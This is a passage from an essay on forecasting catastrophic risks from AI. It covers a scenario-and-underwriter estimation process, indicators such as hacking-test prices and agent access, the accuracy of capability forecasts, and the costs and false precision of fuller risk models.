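1. Scenario writers turn an unimagined catastrophe into a detailed story, with actors, actions and a sequence of events.
2. A separate group of underwriters, who have experience of pricing risks, estimate how often it would happen and how much it would cost.
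3. The underwriters also update their estimates for catastrophes that have really happened.
4. An agency combines the estimates, publishes them with the story, and begins another round.

The mathematics comes from insurance. The total loss by time t is a sum over random events:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

where N is the number of catastrophes by time t and each Z is the loss from one of them. Both are random. If catastrophes of one kind happen at an average rate of λ a year and cost ξ on average, the expected loss is λξ a year. One that happens every 50 years on average and costs $5 billion has an expected loss of $100 million a year.

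Carpenter and colleagues compare the underwriters in this process with an analyst who does no organised speculation and notices each imagined risk with probability π. On average, the analyst's estimate falls short of the underwriters' by (1 − π)λξ for each risk. With ten risks like the one above and a π of 30%, the shortfall is $700 million out of $1 billion. The analyst also underestimates how much losses vary. Speculation helps most in the early rounds, and less if the analyst would soon have learned of the risks anyway. It should stop once another round would cost more than it is worth.

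The central result compares the analyst with the underwriters rather than with the true risk, so it is less impressive than it looks. In the model, the underwriters can misjudge the size of losses, but their errors average out to zero. If a detailed story leads them to set λ too high, their exaggeration appears in the formula as risk that the analyst missed. Detail seems to have had a similar effect on the forecasters in Istanbul.

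Carpenter and colleagues discuss this danger separately and call it "hyperanxiety". If the writers are too anxious but the underwriters grow more sceptical as the imagined calamity gets larger, keeping the two groups apart corrects the error. If both groups are too anxious, the process can lead a regulator to ban or delay AI without good reason, and the analyst who never heard the story may do better. Separation also can't correct a poor choice of stories. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that writers may favour familiar or overdramatic events, and suggest using varied teams and auditing how those teams choose stories.

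As it stands, the process suits sudden catastrophes much better than enabling developments. The full model adds a steady trend and small fluctuations to the sum of catastrophes, but the speculation leaves out these slow components "by intention and assumption". The paper opens with the science-fiction writer Frederik Pohl's remark that a good story should predict the traffic jam rather than the car, yet the process omits harms that, like traffic jams, build up from many small decisions.

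The model also gives each kind of catastrophe a constant rate, but cheaper AI would raise that rate over time. An agency could account for this by sending out the same story every year, updated with the current price, tools and access, and asking for a new estimate. The paper's example, a nerve-agent attack on the New York subway, specifies 20 carriages and 5,000 passengers but not what the AI cost to run or whether the attacker could download it.

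### Watching outside conditions

Planners can also measure enabling developments regularly and redo their estimates when one changes a lot. Most developers promise little of this in their frameworks. Three indicators would cover much of the hospital tree.

| Indicator | What it affects in the tree | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest price of reaching a fixed score on a hacking test | Number of attempts | Leaves out labour and the risk of being caught |
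| Lag between closed and open-weight models | When criminals can privately run a model with a given chance of success | Varies from about three to seven months, depending on the test |
| Access that organisations give to agents | How far a break-in can spread | Few public data |

Researchers already publish prices and lags, but information about access is much scarcer. Ziosi and colleagues report that data on where and how organisations use models are limited, and that researchers often have to reconstruct them from voluntary reports, surveys and public registers. Some developers release anonymised statistics about use, but these don't show whether a hospital's assistant can change prescriptions. Access could become the most important indicator even though it is the least measured, because in the worked example it matters more than price once attempts are cheap enough.

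A hospital could get this information about itself by listing what each agent can read, change and delete. A developer would have to ask its customers, and could start with those whose failure would do the most damage.

### Evidence that these methods improve accuracy

Trend extrapolation has the clearest record, at least for test scores. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) predicted how well AI agents would do on several tests. It used a straight line to predict models' Elo ratings, which come from people comparing two models' answers, from their release dates, and then an S-shaped curve to predict test scores from those ratings. On older data, this method's typical error for leading models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release dates.

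Pimpale and colleagues took harnesses into account by making two forecasts. They predicted that by January 2026 the leading score on the software test SWE-bench Verified would be 54% with a simple harness and 87% with the best. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the test depended heavily on the harness, at about 33% in their simple one and 62.2% in the best public one.

Meserole (2026), who directs the Frontier Model Forum, told a committee of the US Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* that the higher forecast was "largely on point". The leading models scored around 80% at the beginning of 2026, up from roughly 60% at the start of 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview later scored 93%. The forecast was good, but it overestimated the gain during 2025 by about a third.

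The same paper's forecast was less accurate for Cybench, a test of hacking skills that is more relevant to threat models. It predicted a leading score of 66% for January 2026. In April, Anthropic reported that Mythos had completed every task. The extra three months and possible differences in scoring explain some of the gap, but a planner who relied on this forecast would have expected this ability much too late. Meserole cites the Mythos result and argues that AI's hacking abilities are on trend, but doesn't mention the forecast.

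Pimpale and colleagues warned that their extrapolated predictions might be too low because they had not allowed for models using more computing at run time. This enabling development becomes more affordable as prices fall.

Predicting a test score is much easier than predicting harm. Carpenter and colleagues report no trial of their process, and argue that the best way to find out whether it is useful is to run it. Ziosi and colleagues describe AI risk modelling in general as at an early stage compared with risk modelling in other safety-critical industries.

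Planners could run a fair trial with ransomware attacks, which are common enough to count. Two groups of analysts would get the same information about attacks on hospitals and predict the next year's total. One group would have to use price, tools and access as inputs, and the other could use any method. Repeating this for several years and several kinds of crime would show whether the inputs improve the predictions, but not whether they help with engineered pandemics or AI takeovers, where there are no events to count.

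### Costs of a fuller model

Each added indicator brings more work and more false alarms. Suppose each indicator has a 5% chance per quarter of prompting an unnecessary review. With three independent indicators, the chance of at least one false alarm in a quarter is 14%, but with 20 it is 64%, and staff would probably soon stop taking alarms seriously. Planners would do better to choose a few indicators that change an estimate substantially and drop any that stop doing so.

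Numbers can also make an estimate look more certain than it is. Touzet and colleagues warn that people tend to give too much weight to figures, especially precise ones. In the hospital example, an analyst might only be able to put the chance that an attempt gets in between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200. The present risk from criminals would then be between 0.2% and 3.9%, so reporting it as "0.95%" would be misleading.

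The effect of a change is less uncertain than the level of risk. Across that range, the fivefold fall in price multiplies the risk by 2.3 to 4.8. The tree is therefore a reasonable basis for deciding whether a price cut calls for new safeguards, even though it is a poor basis for stating how likely the harm is.

Even if an enabling development raises a risk, it doesn't follow that anyone should try to stop it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* calls generally capable AI "largely desirable" and concludes that much of the work of managing its gradual effects has to happen after people start using it. Low prices and good tools are also largely desirable. A hospital that refused to use cheaper AI would lose a way of finding its own weaknesses, while criminals would still pay $20 an attempt.
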